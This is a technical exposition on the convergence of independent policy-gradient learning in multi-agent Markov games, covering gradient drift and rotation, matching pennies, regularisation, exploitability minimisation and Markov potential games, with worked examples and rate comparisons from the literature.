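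A game with two states, a gate and a field, isolates the effect of visitation. Play starts at the gate with probability 0.9 and in the field with probability 0.1, and γ = 0.9. At the gate, player 1 earns nothing and only player 2 has a choice. It can leave the gate shut, which keeps play there, or open it, which moves play to the field. In the field, only player 1 has a choice. It earns 1 for working and nothing for idling, and play never leaves the field.

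Player 2's policy does not affect player 1's action values in the field, because play never returns to the gate. Working is always worth exactly 1 more than idling. But the share of time spent in the field is 0.1 if player 2 never opens the gate and 0.91 if it always does. The difference between player 1's two gradient entries in the field is ten times this share, so player 2 can raise it from 1 to 9.1 by changing its policy only at the gate.

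Visitation multiplies all of a player's gradient entries in a state by the same positive number, so it can't reverse a preference between two actions there. It only changes how fast the player learns in that state compared with others. To speed up learning in rarely visited states, Ding and colleagues remove this effect by updating with Q_i(s, a_i) alone, but the action values still change as before.

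Yorulmaz and colleagues bound the two kinds of movement separately in a proof about coarse correlated equilibria. Their main algorithm runs on games with a fixed number of rounds, where players can use a different policy in each round, so state visits in one round depend only on the policies in earlier rounds. The algorithm uses smaller step sizes for earlier rounds, so state visits in later rounds change slowly. Stationary policies have no such order, because play can return to a state many times and a change in any state's policy may affect the visits to all the others.

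Neither kind of movement is abrupt. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that when the joint policy moves from π to π′, player i's gradient changes by at most

(2/(1−γ)³) √A_i Σ_j √A_j ‖π_j′ − π_j‖,

where A_j is the number of player j's actions. But a gradient that changes slowly need not get any shorter, because it can keep turning instead.

### Gradients that rotate

The single-player proof would still apply if the players' gradients, stacked into one vector, were the gradient of a single function, because every joint update would then climb that function. A vector field with this property is called conservative. *Gradient play in stochastic games* identifies the lack of this property as a major difficulty in proving convergence for general games.

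The Jacobian of a field lists how each component changes with each variable, and checking whether it is symmetric tests whether the field is conservative. If two players have one adjustable probability each, symmetry requires player 1's slope to change with player 2's probability at the same rate as player 2's slope changes with player 1's probability.

The two-state game fails the test. Let p be the probability that player 1 sends and q the probability that player 2 sends. Solving the value equations gives

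V_1 = [2(1−p)(1+6q) + 6(1−q)(1+6p)] / (1+3p+3q),

V_2 = [6p(1+6q) + 2(1−q)(1+6p)] / (1+3p+3q).

At the equilibrium, where p = 2/3 and q = 5/12, the derivative of player 1's slope with respect to q is −4.65, and the derivative of player 2's slope with respect to p is 3.32. Because the signs are opposite, player 1 has more reason to keep when player 2 sends more, but player 2 has more reason to send when player 1 sends more. Near the equilibrium, the players' strategies therefore circle it.

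Any Jacobian J is the sum of a symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, K = (J − Jᵀ)/2. The symmetric part stretches or shrinks distances along fixed directions, as the gradient of a single function would. The antisymmetric part rotates. If x is the players' displacement from equilibrium, Kx is at right angles to x. A step of ηKx therefore changes the squared distance from ‖x‖² to ‖x‖² + η²‖Kx‖². This moves the players further from equilibrium whenever Kx is nonzero, just as a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle.

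### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, the gradient dynamics are purely rotational. Each of two players shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. As a Markov game, it has one state, and with γ = 0 only the current round counts. Visitation can't change with a single state, so all the drift comes from the action values.

Let player 1 show heads with probability ½ + u and player 2 with probability ½ + v. The only equilibrium is u = v = 0, and player 1's value is 4uv. Heads is worth 2v to player 1 and tails is worth −2v. For player 2, heads is worth −2u and tails 2u. As long as all probabilities stay between 0 and 1, the gradient update is

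u ← u + 2ηv,

v ← v − 2ηu.

The new squared distance from equilibrium is

(u + 2ηv)² + (v − 2ηu)² = (1 + 4η²)(u² + v²),

because the two cross terms cancel. The distance grows at every step, whatever the starting point.

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 4% per update. Going from a distance of 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies the squared distance by 100, which takes ln 100 / ln 1.04, or about 117 updates. During those updates, the players circle the equilibrium almost four times, at about 32 updates per turn. With η = 0.01, the same growth takes about 11,500 updates. Shrinking η over time can keep the growth bounded, but it can't bring the players closer to the equilibrium, because every factor 1 + 4η² is above 1.

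The edge of the policy set doesn't bring the players back to equilibrium either. Once the distance has reached 0.5, each further update either stays inside the set and increases the distance, or hits the edge, where at least one player shows the same side every time. In both cases the distance remains at least 0.5. The two players' gaps then add up to 2|u| + 2|v| ≥ 1, so the Nash gap stays at or above 0.5. If the run started at u = 0.05 and v = 0, the Nash gap was only 0.1 at the beginning, so later learning would not improve even a best-iterate guarantee.

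Separating improvement from drift explains how this can happen with bounded values. In each update, player 1's own step changes player 1's value by 8ηv², and player 2's step changes it by −8ηu² − 16η²uv. Over a full rotation, u² and v² are about equal on average, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. Player 1's value keeps swinging around zero while both players' gradients grow. Ding and colleagues note that the method they prove convergent for potential games can diverge in zero-sum matrix games, as Bailey and Piliouras showed in 2019.

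### Why averaging the policies does not carry over

In matching pennies, the players move away from the equilibrium but circle around it, so their average position stays close to it. With η = 0.1 and a start at distance 0.05 from the equilibrium, the average of the first 117 joint policies is 0.022 away, while the next joint policy is 0.496 away.

This works in every two-player zero-sum matrix game if the step size is suitably small. Let x_t and y_t be the players' strategies at step t, let g_t be player 1's gradient and let x′ be any fixed alternative strategy. If g_t points strongly towards x′, the update moves player 1 closer to x′, and it can only do so by a limited amount in total. With D as the largest distance between two strategies, this gives

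(1/T) Σ_t g_t · (x′ − x_t) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2.

The inequality holds whatever the opponent does. With η proportional to 1/√T, the right side also shrinks like 1/√T. Call it ε.

The rest of the proof relies on matrix-game payoffs being linear in each player's strategy. Because they are linear in x, g_t · (x′ − x_t) is exactly what player 1 would have gained at step t by playing x′, so its average gain from any fixed alternative (its average regret) is at most ε. Because they are linear in y, the average payoff of x′ against y_1, …, y_T equals its payoff against the average strategy ȳ. The same holds for player 2. Adding the two players' inequalities cancels the payoffs from actual play, because the game is zero-sum, and gives V_1(x′, ȳ) − V_1(x̄, y′) ≤ 2ε for all x′ and y′. The averaged strategies therefore have a Nash gap of at most 2ε.

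Concavity would be enough for the step that uses gradients to bound gains, because a concave function lies below its tangent, so a gain can't exceed the gradient's estimate. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives a single-player example where concavity fails. The player earns a reward of 1 only by making the right choice in two states in a row. A policy that makes each right choice with probability 3/4 has value 9/16, and one that does so with probability 1/4 has value 1/16. The average of the two policies makes each right choice with probability 1/2 and has value 1/4, which is less than the average of their values, 5/16.

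The two-state game behaves the same way when player 2 always sends. If player 1 sends with probability p, its value is 14(1−p)/(4+3p), which is 3.5 if it always keeps, 1.27 if it sends half the time and 0 if it always sends. Extrapolating linearly from the gradient at p = 0.5 gives a gain of 1.62 from switching to always keeping, but the true gain is 2.23.

The true gain from switching to a fixed alternative policy weights each state's advantage by how often play would visit that state after the switch. The gradient uses current visits instead, so it can underestimate the gain. Gradient domination corrects for this at a single joint policy, but that is not enough for the averaging argument, which adds up positive and negative terms for one fixed alternative over the whole run, while both sets of weights change as the players learn.

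Suppose the advantage of some action alternates between +1 and −1. With equal weights, the advantages over two rounds sum to zero. But if a player that switched to this action would reach the state with weight 0.9 in the +1 round and 0.1 in the −1 round, the weighted sum is 0.8. The player may therefore miss a large gain while learning nothing from its gradients. Yorulmaz and colleagues call these unknown, changing weights a central obstruction to using the matrix-game argument in Markov games.

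Averaging the opponent's policies also fails. In the two-state game, if player 1 always keeps, it earns 8 when player 2 always keeps and 3.5 when player 2 always sends, an average of 5.75. Against the average of those two policies, in which player 2 sends half the time, player 1 earns only 4.4. So even if no player could have gained much by playing any one fixed policy throughout the run, the averaged policies could still have a large Nash gap.

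## Lipschitz-type bounds on the equilibrium gap: which hold and which fail

A player's value is generally not concave in its policy, and the value of an averaged policy is generally not the average of the values, so proofs about Markov games rely on other inequalities. These relate the Nash gap to the players' gradients, the lengths of their steps and the distance to the nearest equilibrium. Some hold in every finite discounted Markov game, while others hold only in special classes or after the players' rewards are changed.

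### The gap is Lipschitz in the joint policy

A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed constant times the distance its input moves. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every player's value is Lipschitz with constant L = √A/(1−γ)², the same constant that bounded the drift.

Player i's gap is its best-response value minus its current value, so the only new step is to show that the best-response value is Lipschitz too. Let π_i′ be a best response before the other players move. If the others move by a total distance x, π_i′ loses at most Lx, and the new best response earns at least as much as π_i′ does. The best-response value therefore falls by at most Lx. Exchanging "before" and "after" shows that it also rises by at most Lx. Adding the change in the current value gives

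|gap_i(π′) − gap_i(π)| ≤ L‖π_i′ − π_i‖ + 2L Σ_{j≠i} ‖π_j′ − π_j‖.

The Nash gap is the largest of these gaps, so it changes by at most 2L Σ_j ‖π_j′ − π_j‖.

This bound implies that the Nash gap is at most 2Lx when the players' policies are within a total distance x of an equilibrium, so the gap converges to zero if the policies converge to an equilibrium. It also implies that one update can change the gap by at most 2nηL². But this limit applies equally to increases and decreases, so it doesn't rule out the slow increase of the Nash gap in matching pennies.

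The constant is also conservative. In the two-state game, where rewards go up to 3 and L is three times as large, the first update with η = 0.4 changes the Nash gap by 0.18, while the bound is about 38.

### The gradient is Lipschitz

For rewards between −1 and 1, Giannou and colleagues bound the change in player i's gradient by

(3√A_i/(1−γ)³) Σ_j √A_j ‖π_j′ − π_j‖.

This bound has the same form as the one in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, with 3 in place of 2. The constant contains three factors of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). Two come from the gradient formula, which includes the horizon itself and action values that can be as large as 1/(1−γ). The third appears because a small change of policy acts at every step, so its effect on later states accumulates. Increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the constant by 1,000.

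The constant depends on the number of players only when a proof treats all the updates at once. When only player i's policy changes, it is 3A_i/(1−γ)³ regardless of the number of other players. If each of the n players has A actions, stacking all the gradients into one vector gives a constant of 3nA/(1−γ)³, which grows linearly with n even though the number of joint actions grows exponentially. But with ten players, five actions each and γ = 0.99, the constant is still 150 million, so a proof that requires the step size η to be at most its inverse limits η to about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

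Giannou and colleagues apply the bound to the error caused by deliberate exploration. A player that mixes in uniformly random actions with probability ε changes its policy by at most √(SA)·ε, so the systematic error in its estimated gradient is at most 3nA^{3/2}√S·ε/(1−γ)³. With two players, two states, two actions and γ = 3/4, this is 1,536ε. Gradients in such a game have length at most 22.6, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.015.

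### The gap is at most a constant times the step length over η

If a player's policy barely changes when it applies its update, its equilibrium gap is small. This follows from gradient domination and the geometry of projection, and it holds however the other players change their policies in the same update.

Let π_i⁺ be player i's policy after the update. It is the valid policy nearest to π_i + ηg_i, so the line from π_i⁺ to π_i + ηg_i makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from π_i⁺ to any other valid policy π̄_i:

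(π_i + ηg_i − π_i⁺) · (π̄_i − π_i⁺) ≤ 0.

Rearranging and dividing by η gives

g_i · (π̄_i − π_i⁺) ≤ (1/η)(π_i⁺ − π_i) · (π̄_i − π_i⁺) ≤ √(2S) · h_i,

where h_i is the step length divided by η, and √(2S) is the greatest distance between two policies in a game with S states. The gain that the gradient predicts starts from π_i rather than π_i⁺. The difference is g_i · (π_i⁺ − π_i), which is at most ηLh_i. Gradient domination then gives

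gap_i(π) ≤ C(√(2S) + ηL) · h_i.

In the two-state game, player 1's first step with η = 0.4 has length 0.141, so h_1 = 0.354. Player 1 chooses in only one state, so √2 replaces √(2S) and the first term is 0.5. The second term, computed exactly, is 0.05. Multiplying the sum of the two terms by the mismatch coefficient of 1.6 gives a bound of 0.88, compared with a true gap of 0.4.

Both sides of the inequality refer to the joint policy before the update, so drift doesn't enter. A convergence proof then only has to show that the players cannot keep moving. Suppose the squared lengths of all players' steps over the whole run add up to at most M. Squaring the inequality and averaging over T updates gives

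(1/T) Σ_t NashGap(π_t)² ≤ C²(√(2S) + ηL)² · M/(η²T).

The average and smallest Nash gaps therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. If M does not depend on T, the steps tend to zero, so the last policy's gap does too, though the inequality gives no rate for it. A potential function provides such an M, but matching pennies has none because the steps grow as the players spiral outwards.

A bound on the sum of squared step lengths does not prove that the policies converge. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have squares that sum to less than 1.65, but their total length is infinite. Policies taking such steps could keep moving along a connected set of equilibria while the equilibrium gap tends to zero.

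Noisy gradients complicate the argument because a poor estimate alone can make a player take a long step. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* handles this by averaging a batch of episodes before each update and using the standard analysis of projected gradient ascent on smooth functions. Leonardos and colleagues had earlier used the Moreau envelope, a smoothing device, for the same part of the argument in Markov potential games.

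### The best response is not Lipschitz

In general, a small change in the other players' policies can cause a large change in a player's best response, because best responses jump at ties. Proofs in which one player learns much faster than the other rely on the best response changing only a little when the other player's policy does, so that the faster player can stay close to it.

In matching pennies, if player 2 shows heads with probability ½ + v, player 1's best response is always heads when v is positive and always tails when v is negative. An arbitrarily small change in v can therefore flip the best response, so it is not Lipschitz in v, although its value, 2|v|, is continuous. The flip happens at v = 0, where player 1 is indifferent between heads and tails. Such ties are common at equilibria, because a player who randomises at equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it uses.

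Regularisation removes the jump by adding a reward for randomness or a penalty for concentrated play. Suppose player 1 also receives τ times the entropy of its policy, which is largest when its actions are equally likely. Its best response is then to show heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−4v/τ)). The slope of this function is at most 1/τ, so the best response is Lipschitz. With τ = 0.1, the same change in v moves the probability of heads only from 0.49 to 0.51.

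In a Markov game, a player's value is not concave in its policy, and the penalty has to account for this. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* subtracts (μ/2)‖λ_2‖² from player 2's utility, where λ_2 is player 2's occupancy measure. The utility is concave in λ_2, and the penalty makes it strongly concave, so player 2 has a unique best response to each policy of player 1. The paper proves in its continuity theorem that this best response is Lipschitz in player 1's policy.

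The usual result for constrained problems is weaker. It says that the best response moves by at most a constant times the square root of the opponent's move. If the opponent moves by 0.0001, the square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger, and this ratio grows as the moves shrink. Player 1 also affects the transitions, so its policy changes which occupancy measures player 2 can achieve. For this reason, *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024), which used a similar penalty, obtained only a weaker form of continuity. The newer proof works with policies instead, because the set of policies available to player 2 never changes. It shows that the gain still available to player 2 is at most a constant times the square of its effective gradient, a property known as the proximal Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

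Regularisation introduces bias, because an equilibrium of the regularised game is usually not an equilibrium of the original one. The entries of λ_2 sum to one, so the quadratic penalty is at most μ/2, and so is the original Nash gap at the regularised equilibrium. In *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, a penalty of weight ν adds an error term of ν/(1−γ)², which is 100ν when γ = 0.9. With an entropy bonus at every step, the bias is at most τ log A/(1−γ). A smaller weight reduces the bias but makes the best response steep again.

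Regularisation can also slow learning and make it less independent. Song, Lee and Yang (2023) note in *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* that the running times of regularised methods usually grow in inverse proportion to the regularisation weight. Letting the weight go to zero to reach a true equilibrium may therefore lose a fast convergence rate. In *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, the quadratic penalty depends on both players' policies, so each player must use an inexact estimate of its own gradient unless the players share their policies.

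### How much regularisation general-sum games need

With enough entropy, independent learning converges even when the rewards are unrelated. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, prove this for static games, which have a single state and no future. Natural policy gradient rescales the softmax gradient to cancel the factor that slows learning about rarely used actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an entropy weight of τ, each player's update is

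π_i(a_i) ← a number proportional to π_i(a_i)^{1−ητ} · exp(η r̄_i(a_i)),

where r̄_i(a_i) is the action's average reward against the others' current policies. The target is a quantal response equilibrium, at which every player is playing its best response in the regularised game.

The proof tracks the distance, in log-probabilities, between each player's policy and its regularised best response. A player's own update multiplies this distance by 1−ητ. The other players' updates move the best response, but by no more than 2η Σ_i A_i times the largest distance among the players. After k updates, the regularised gap is therefore at most a constant times

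(1 − ητ + 2η Σ_i A_i)^k.

This shrinks geometrically if τ > 2 Σ_i A_i and the step size is small enough (η ≤ 1/τ suffices). The drift remains, but the entropy term moves each player towards its best response faster than the other players can shift that response.

The condition on τ is very demanding, since it requires τ to exceed 8 for two players with two actions each. Even if one action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0, a player at the regularised equilibrium chooses the better action at most 53.1% of the time. The gap in the original game can then be 0.469, hardly better than the 0.5 from choosing at random. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence mainly to near-uniform policies.

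In the experiments, much less regularisation was enough. For a random game with three players, who had three, four and five actions, the theorem requires τ above 24, but Sun and colleagues found geometric convergence at about 0.1. They found no convergence with zero or negligible regularisation. In another experiment, five players in a ring, each with ten actions, played zero-sum games with their neighbours. Moderate regularisation led to a fairly small Nash gap, while too much led to convergence with a larger gap.

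They also ran the method on a random Markov game with three players, five states and five actions per player. The regularised gap behaved much as it had in the static games, but they have no theorem for this case. A proof would also have to bound how fast the action values change with the policies in future states. That bound grows with the horizon, so the required τ would presumably grow too. Random games may also be easier than the worst cases that a theorem has to cover.

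### When a small gap means a nearby equilibrium

A small distance to equilibrium always implies a small gap. The reverse inequality, known as an error bound, is

distance from π to the equilibrium set ≤ (1/c) · gap(π), for some c > 0.

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, each state s has a matrix game whose payoffs are the equilibrium action values in s. Song and colleagues use an earlier result that the two players' gaps in this matrix game add up to at least c_+ times the distance between their strategies in s and the set of equilibrium strategies there. The constant c_+ is positive but depends on the game. For example, multiplying all the payoffs in matching pennies by 0.001 shrinks the gaps by the same factor but leaves the distances unchanged, so c_+ becomes a thousand times smaller.

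An error bound matters because it can turn a slow rate into a geometric one. Suppose that each step of some method reduces the squared distance to equilibrium by at least κ times the squared gap. On its own, this implies only that the average gap falls like 1/√T. With the error bound, the squared gap is at least c² times the squared distance, so

distance_{t+1}² ≤ (1 − κc²) · distance_t²,

and the distance shrinks by a constant factor at every step. This is known as a linear rate. The error bound doesn't supply the reduction itself. Matching pennies has an error bound, yet plain gradient play moves away from its equilibrium.

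Zero-sum games also have a convex set of equilibria in each state, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* points out that in general-sum games the set need not be convex and different equilibria can have different values.

In a small coordination game, two players each choose A or B. Both earn 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. Halfway between these, each player chooses A half the time and could gain 0.25 by switching alone to always choosing A. If one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, they earn nothing. A step towards one equilibrium can also be a step away from the other, so a proof can't measure progress towards all of them at once.

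The error bound can fail when the set of equilibria has a corner. Suppose two players each choose safe or risky, and both lose 1 if they both choose risky and get 0 otherwise. A pair of policies is an equilibrium exactly when at least one player always chooses safe, so the equilibria form two edges of a square. If both players choose risky with probability d, each player's gap is d², but one of them would have to change its probability by d to reach an equilibrium. The ratio of distance to gap is therefore proportional to 1/d, which grows without limit as d shrinks, so no positive c works. A weaker bound that uses the square root of the gap holds here, but it is too weak for the proof of a linear rate.

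### The gap does not fall at every step

An update can increase the Nash gap, so the simplest proof, which would show that every update reduces it, fails. In the two-state game, the gap rises at the first update from equal probabilities. With η = 0.4, player 1's gap falls from 0.4 to 0.05, but player 2's rises from 0.4 to 0.58. A smaller step doesn't prevent this, since the Nash gap still rises by about 0.52η for small η. Each player raises its own value against the others' current policies, but the gap also depends on what the others could gain, which no player's gradient includes.

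One alternative is to minimise the gap itself. The usual choice of function is exploitability, the sum of the players' gaps, which is also zero exactly at the Nash equilibria. Because each gap contains a maximum, exploitability can have a kink wherever a player's best response changes. In matching pennies it equals 2|u| + 2|v|, which has its sharpest kink at the equilibrium.

*Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) uses generalised gradients at the kinks. These include all the limits of nearby gradients and the averages of those limits. At v = 0, the generalised gradient of 2|v| is the whole interval from −2 to 2. Each player takes a gradient step against an opponent that is already best-responding to it. In a two-player zero-sum game, this locally reduces exploitability, because the values from actual play cancel in the sum, leaving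 one term that depends only on player 1's policy and another that depends only on player 2's. With general rewards, the terms do not separate, and player i would need to know the other players' rewards to calculate its part of the gradient.

The Moreau envelope removes the kinks. In its standard form, it replaces a function's value at a point by the best value at any point, minus a penalty for distance. Goktas and Greenwald (2022), in *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond*, apply a variant to the deviations:

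φ_α(π) = max over π′ of { Σ_i [V_i(π_i′, π_-i) − V_i(π)] − (α/2)‖π′ − π‖² }.

At an equilibrium, the best deviation is to keep the current strategy, which incurs no penalty, so the smoothed exploitability φ_α is still zero there. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, φ_α equals 4(u² + v²)/α, so a smooth quadratic replaces the kink. Gradient descent on φ_α leads straight to the equilibrium, unlike ordinary gradient play.

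Goktas and Greenwald prove that if the sum of gains inside the maximum has an ℓ-Lipschitz gradient, then φ_α has an (ℓ + ℓ²/α)-Lipschitz gradient. They assume that each player's utility is concave in its own action, which is false for policies in a Markov game. But if α exceeds the smoothness constant β of the values, the penalty makes the expression inside the maximum strongly concave in π′, so the maximiser is unique. φ_α is still positive away from equilibrium, because gradient domination guarantees some player a direction of first-order improvement there, and a short enough step in that direction gains more than its penalty. However, β is already 192 for two actions, γ = 3/4 and rewards between 0 and 1, and with a penalty this large φ_α measures only the gains from very small deviations.

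The algorithm runs an inner loop to find the best penalised deviation, then takes a step to reduce φ_α. To reach a point where the gradient of φ_α is nearly zero, it needs a number of outer steps proportional to 1/ε, each with log(1/ε) inner steps. Even in experiments where the algorithm reached an equilibrium, exploitability rose before it fell.

A near-zero gradient of φ_α does not guarantee an equilibrium, because φ_α need not be convex. In the coordination game, suppose both players choose A with probability 2/3. Each could gain 1/3 by always choosing A, yet the gradient of exploitability is zero. Smoothing does not remove such points. For every α, φ_α is zero at the mixed equilibrium, where both players choose A with probability 1/3, and also when both always choose A. It is positive on the line between these two points, so it has a maximum along that line. By symmetry, its slope perpendicular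 to the line is zero there too, so the whole gradient vanishes. Ordinary gradient play would not stop at such a point, because both players' own gradients point towards A.

Goktas and Greenwald need an extra condition, such as invexity, to guarantee an equilibrium. Invexity means that every stationary point is a global minimum. They also obtain fast convergence of the last iterate if φ_α satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, meaning that its squared projected gradient is at least a constant times φ_α. The coordination game violates both conditions.

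Goktas, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Horizon Markov Economies*, extend the approach to Markov games in which a player's options may depend on the others' actions. Their algorithm takes polynomial time to find a policy close to one where the generalised gradient of exploitability is nearly zero. The theorem assumes smooth rewards, transitions and policies, action values that are concave in the policy parameters, bounded mismatch coefficients, and a simulator that returns derivatives. They call this "arguably a relatively weak theoretical conclusion" because it covers only necessary conditions for an equilibrium. In their simulated economies, however, the method brought exploitability close to zero.

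*Convex Markov Games* (2024) instead minimises an upper bound on exploitability based on projected gradients, while gradually reducing an entropy bonus. It reports good results in practice, but the bound is also non-convex, so descent may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

Regularised zero-sum games avoid this difficulty. Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove that a regularised zero-sum Markov game has a unique equilibrium, and that with an entropy bonus the sum of the two players' regularised gaps is smooth. This sum also satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition whose constant depends on the current policies. Wherever that constant is positive, a zero gradient implies a zero regularised gap.

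## Potential and near-potential games

In a Markov potential game, a single potential function changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever that player alone changes its policy. Each player's gradient is therefore part of the potential function's gradient, so independent learners together perform gradient ascent on that function, and the single-player convergence proof applies. Few games have this property exactly, and the convergence guarantee weakens quickly when the property holds only approximately.

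### One function for all players

The definition comes from Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*. It requires a potential function Φ with

V_i(π_i′, π_-i) − V_i(π_i, π_-i) = Φ(π_i′, π_-i) − Φ(π_i, π_-i)

for every player i, every starting state and all policies. If all players have the same reward, their shared value is such a function. In general, player i's value is Φ plus a term that its own policy does not affect:

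V_i(π) = Φ(π) + U_i(π_-i).

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a potential game with a single state. Two players each choose to cooperate or betray. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. Betraying always raises a player's own payoff by 1, so Φ can be the number of players who betray. U_1 is −1 if player 2 cooperates and −4 if player 2 betrays. When both switch from cooperating to betraying, Φ rises from 0 to 2 while each player's value falls from −1 to −2. Each player's betrayal harms the other, but the harm to player i is in U_i, which affects neither player i's gradient nor its gap.

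### The convergence proof

Since U_i does not depend on π_i, player i's gradient g_i(π) equals the gradient of Φ with respect to player i's probabilities. Projecting the joint policy is the same as projecting each player's policy separately, because the squared distance between joint policies is a sum over players and each player's probabilities have their own constraints. One simultaneous update by all players is therefore one projected gradient step on Φ.

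Leonardos and colleagues prove that Φ is smooth with constant β = 2nγA/(1−γ)³, where A is the largest number of actions any player has. With η = 1/β, the ascent argument for a single player gives

Φ(π⁺) − Φ(π) ≥ (1/(2η)) Σ_i ‖π_i⁺ − π_i‖².

The left side already includes the effect of all players moving at once, so no drift term is left over. Let R be the difference between the largest and smallest values of Φ. With rewards between 0 and 1, R is at most n/(1−γ), because the players can get from any joint policy to any other by switching one at a time, and each switch changes Φ by at most 1/(1−γ). Summing the inequality over the run shows that the squared step lengths add up to at most 2ηR, however long the run is. The step-length bound on the gap then gives

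(1/T) Σ_t NashGap(π_t)² ≤ 2C²(√(2S) + ηL)² R / (ηT).

The right side falls to ε² after on the order of nSA·C²R/((1−γ)³ε²) updates. With two players, two states, two actions each, γ = 3/4 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2.6 million times C².

The theorem bounds an average, so it guarantees a gap of at most ε for some policy in the run but not for the last one. *Gradient play in stochastic games* also proves that the gap tends to zero, without a rate for the final policy. Φ rises at every step, but the gap need not fall. In the earlier coordination game, where matching on A gives a reward of 2 and matching on B gives 1, suppose both players start by choosing A with probability 0.34. Their gap is 0.013, because they are close to the mixed equilibrium at 1/3. As they move towards A, their shared reward keeps rising, but the gap climbs to about 0.33 before it falls to zero, so a run stopped partway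 could end with a much larger gap than it started with.

No player observes Φ, and players cannot use their own values to find a good past policy, because those values may fall while Φ rises, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A policy chosen at random from the run has a gap of at most √3·ε with probability at least 2/3, but all the players would have to pick the same round.

### Which games have a potential

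A Markov game may not be a Markov potential game even if every state is a potential game when taken by itself. Leonardos and colleagues give a two-state counterexample. Player A earns 2 per step in state 0 and player B earns 2 per step in state 1, regardless of their actions. Each chooses 0 or 1, and the state changes exactly when their choices differ. Because actions don't affect immediate rewards, each state is trivially a potential game. But in state 0, player A wants the choices to match and player B wants them to differ, so they are playing matching pennies over the transitions.

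This game has no deterministic equilibrium, whereas every Markov potential game has one. If the players start from a joint policy that maximises Φ and switch in turn to deterministic best responses, no switch can lower Φ. The final joint policy therefore still maximises Φ, so it is a deterministic equilibrium.

Agreement about which states are better is not enough either. In another of their examples, two players stay in a coordination game only while both choose action 0. Otherwise they move to a second state for good. If they choose action 0 with probabilities p and q, player i's value from the first state is

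V_i = [φ(π) + u_i(π_-i)] / (1 − γpq),

where φ is the potential of the immediate rewards. The numerator separates as it should, but player i's own probability also appears in the denominator, so it changes how much u_i counts.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* uses a general test for potential games, in which players switch policies one at a time until they return to the joint policy they started from. In a potential game, the gains that players get from their own switches must add up to zero, because Φ has returned to its starting value. The paper applies this test to a repeated prisoner's dilemma whose state records whether both players cooperated in the previous round. A player can always betray, always cooperate, or cooperate only after mutual cooperation (conditional). With γ = 0.9, a fully accurate record and a start in the cooperative state, the gains are as follows.

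| Player who switches | From | To | Other player's policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always betray | Conditional | Conditional | 8 |
| 2 | Conditional | Always cooperate | Conditional | 0 |
| 1 | Conditional | Always betray | Always cooperate | 10 |
| 2 | Always cooperate | Conditional | Always betray | 9 |

The total is 27, so the repeated game has no potential function, even though its rewards form a potential game in both states.

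Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a state in which the players' interests are opposed. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, two players play a constant-sum game, then move to a state that gives each player the reward the other just received, scaled up to cancel the discount. Both players receive the same total over the two states, so they share an objective.

Some conditions do guarantee a potential. One is that every state is a potential game and actions do not affect transitions. Another covers players with separate states. *Gradient play in stochastic games* applies it to wireless users who share a channel and drain their own batteries by transmitting. If x_i is the strength of user i's signal and b_i its battery level, user i's reward is

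log(1 + x_i / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} x_j)) + w·b_i

for some weight w. This equals log(1 + Σ_j x_j) + w Σ_j b_j minus terms that involve only the other users, so the sum of the first two terms serves as a shared reward. The users' policies may depend only on their own batteries. If others could react to b_i, the subtracted terms would depend on user i's policy too.

The proof also works if Φ changes by a fixed positive multiple of each player's gain, since this only rescales the players' step sizes. An ordinal potential needs only to rise exactly when the deviating player gains, so it covers more games, including the coordination example above. But Leonardos and colleagues cannot bound its smoothness, so they give no rate.

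### What the rates depend on

Ding and colleagues measure learning by Nash regret, the average over the run of the Nash gap:

NashRegret(T) = (1/T) Σ_t max over i of gap_i(π_t).

Unlike ordinary regret, it compares each round with a best response to that round's policies.

The table compares how many updates suffice when players know their gradients exactly, omitting numerical constants. D is the largest ratio between a state's visitation under any joint policy and its starting probability. M is the largest ratio between a state's visitation under any two joint policies. D̃ replaces the starting distribution in D with whichever distribution makes the largest ratio smallest, so it is at most S.

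| Source | Setting | Updates for a gap of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Standard gradient | nSA·D²R / ((1−γ)⁵ε²) |
| *Gradient play in stochastic games* | Standard gradient | nSA·M²R / ((1−γ)³ε²) |
| Ding and colleagues | No visitation factor, fixed step size | nA·min(D, S)⁴R / ((1−γ)⁶ε²) |
| Ding and colleagues | No visitation factor, step size falling with T | n²A²·D̃²R / ((1−γ)⁹ε⁴) |
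| Ding and colleagues | No visitation factor, identical rewards | nA·D̃ / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) |

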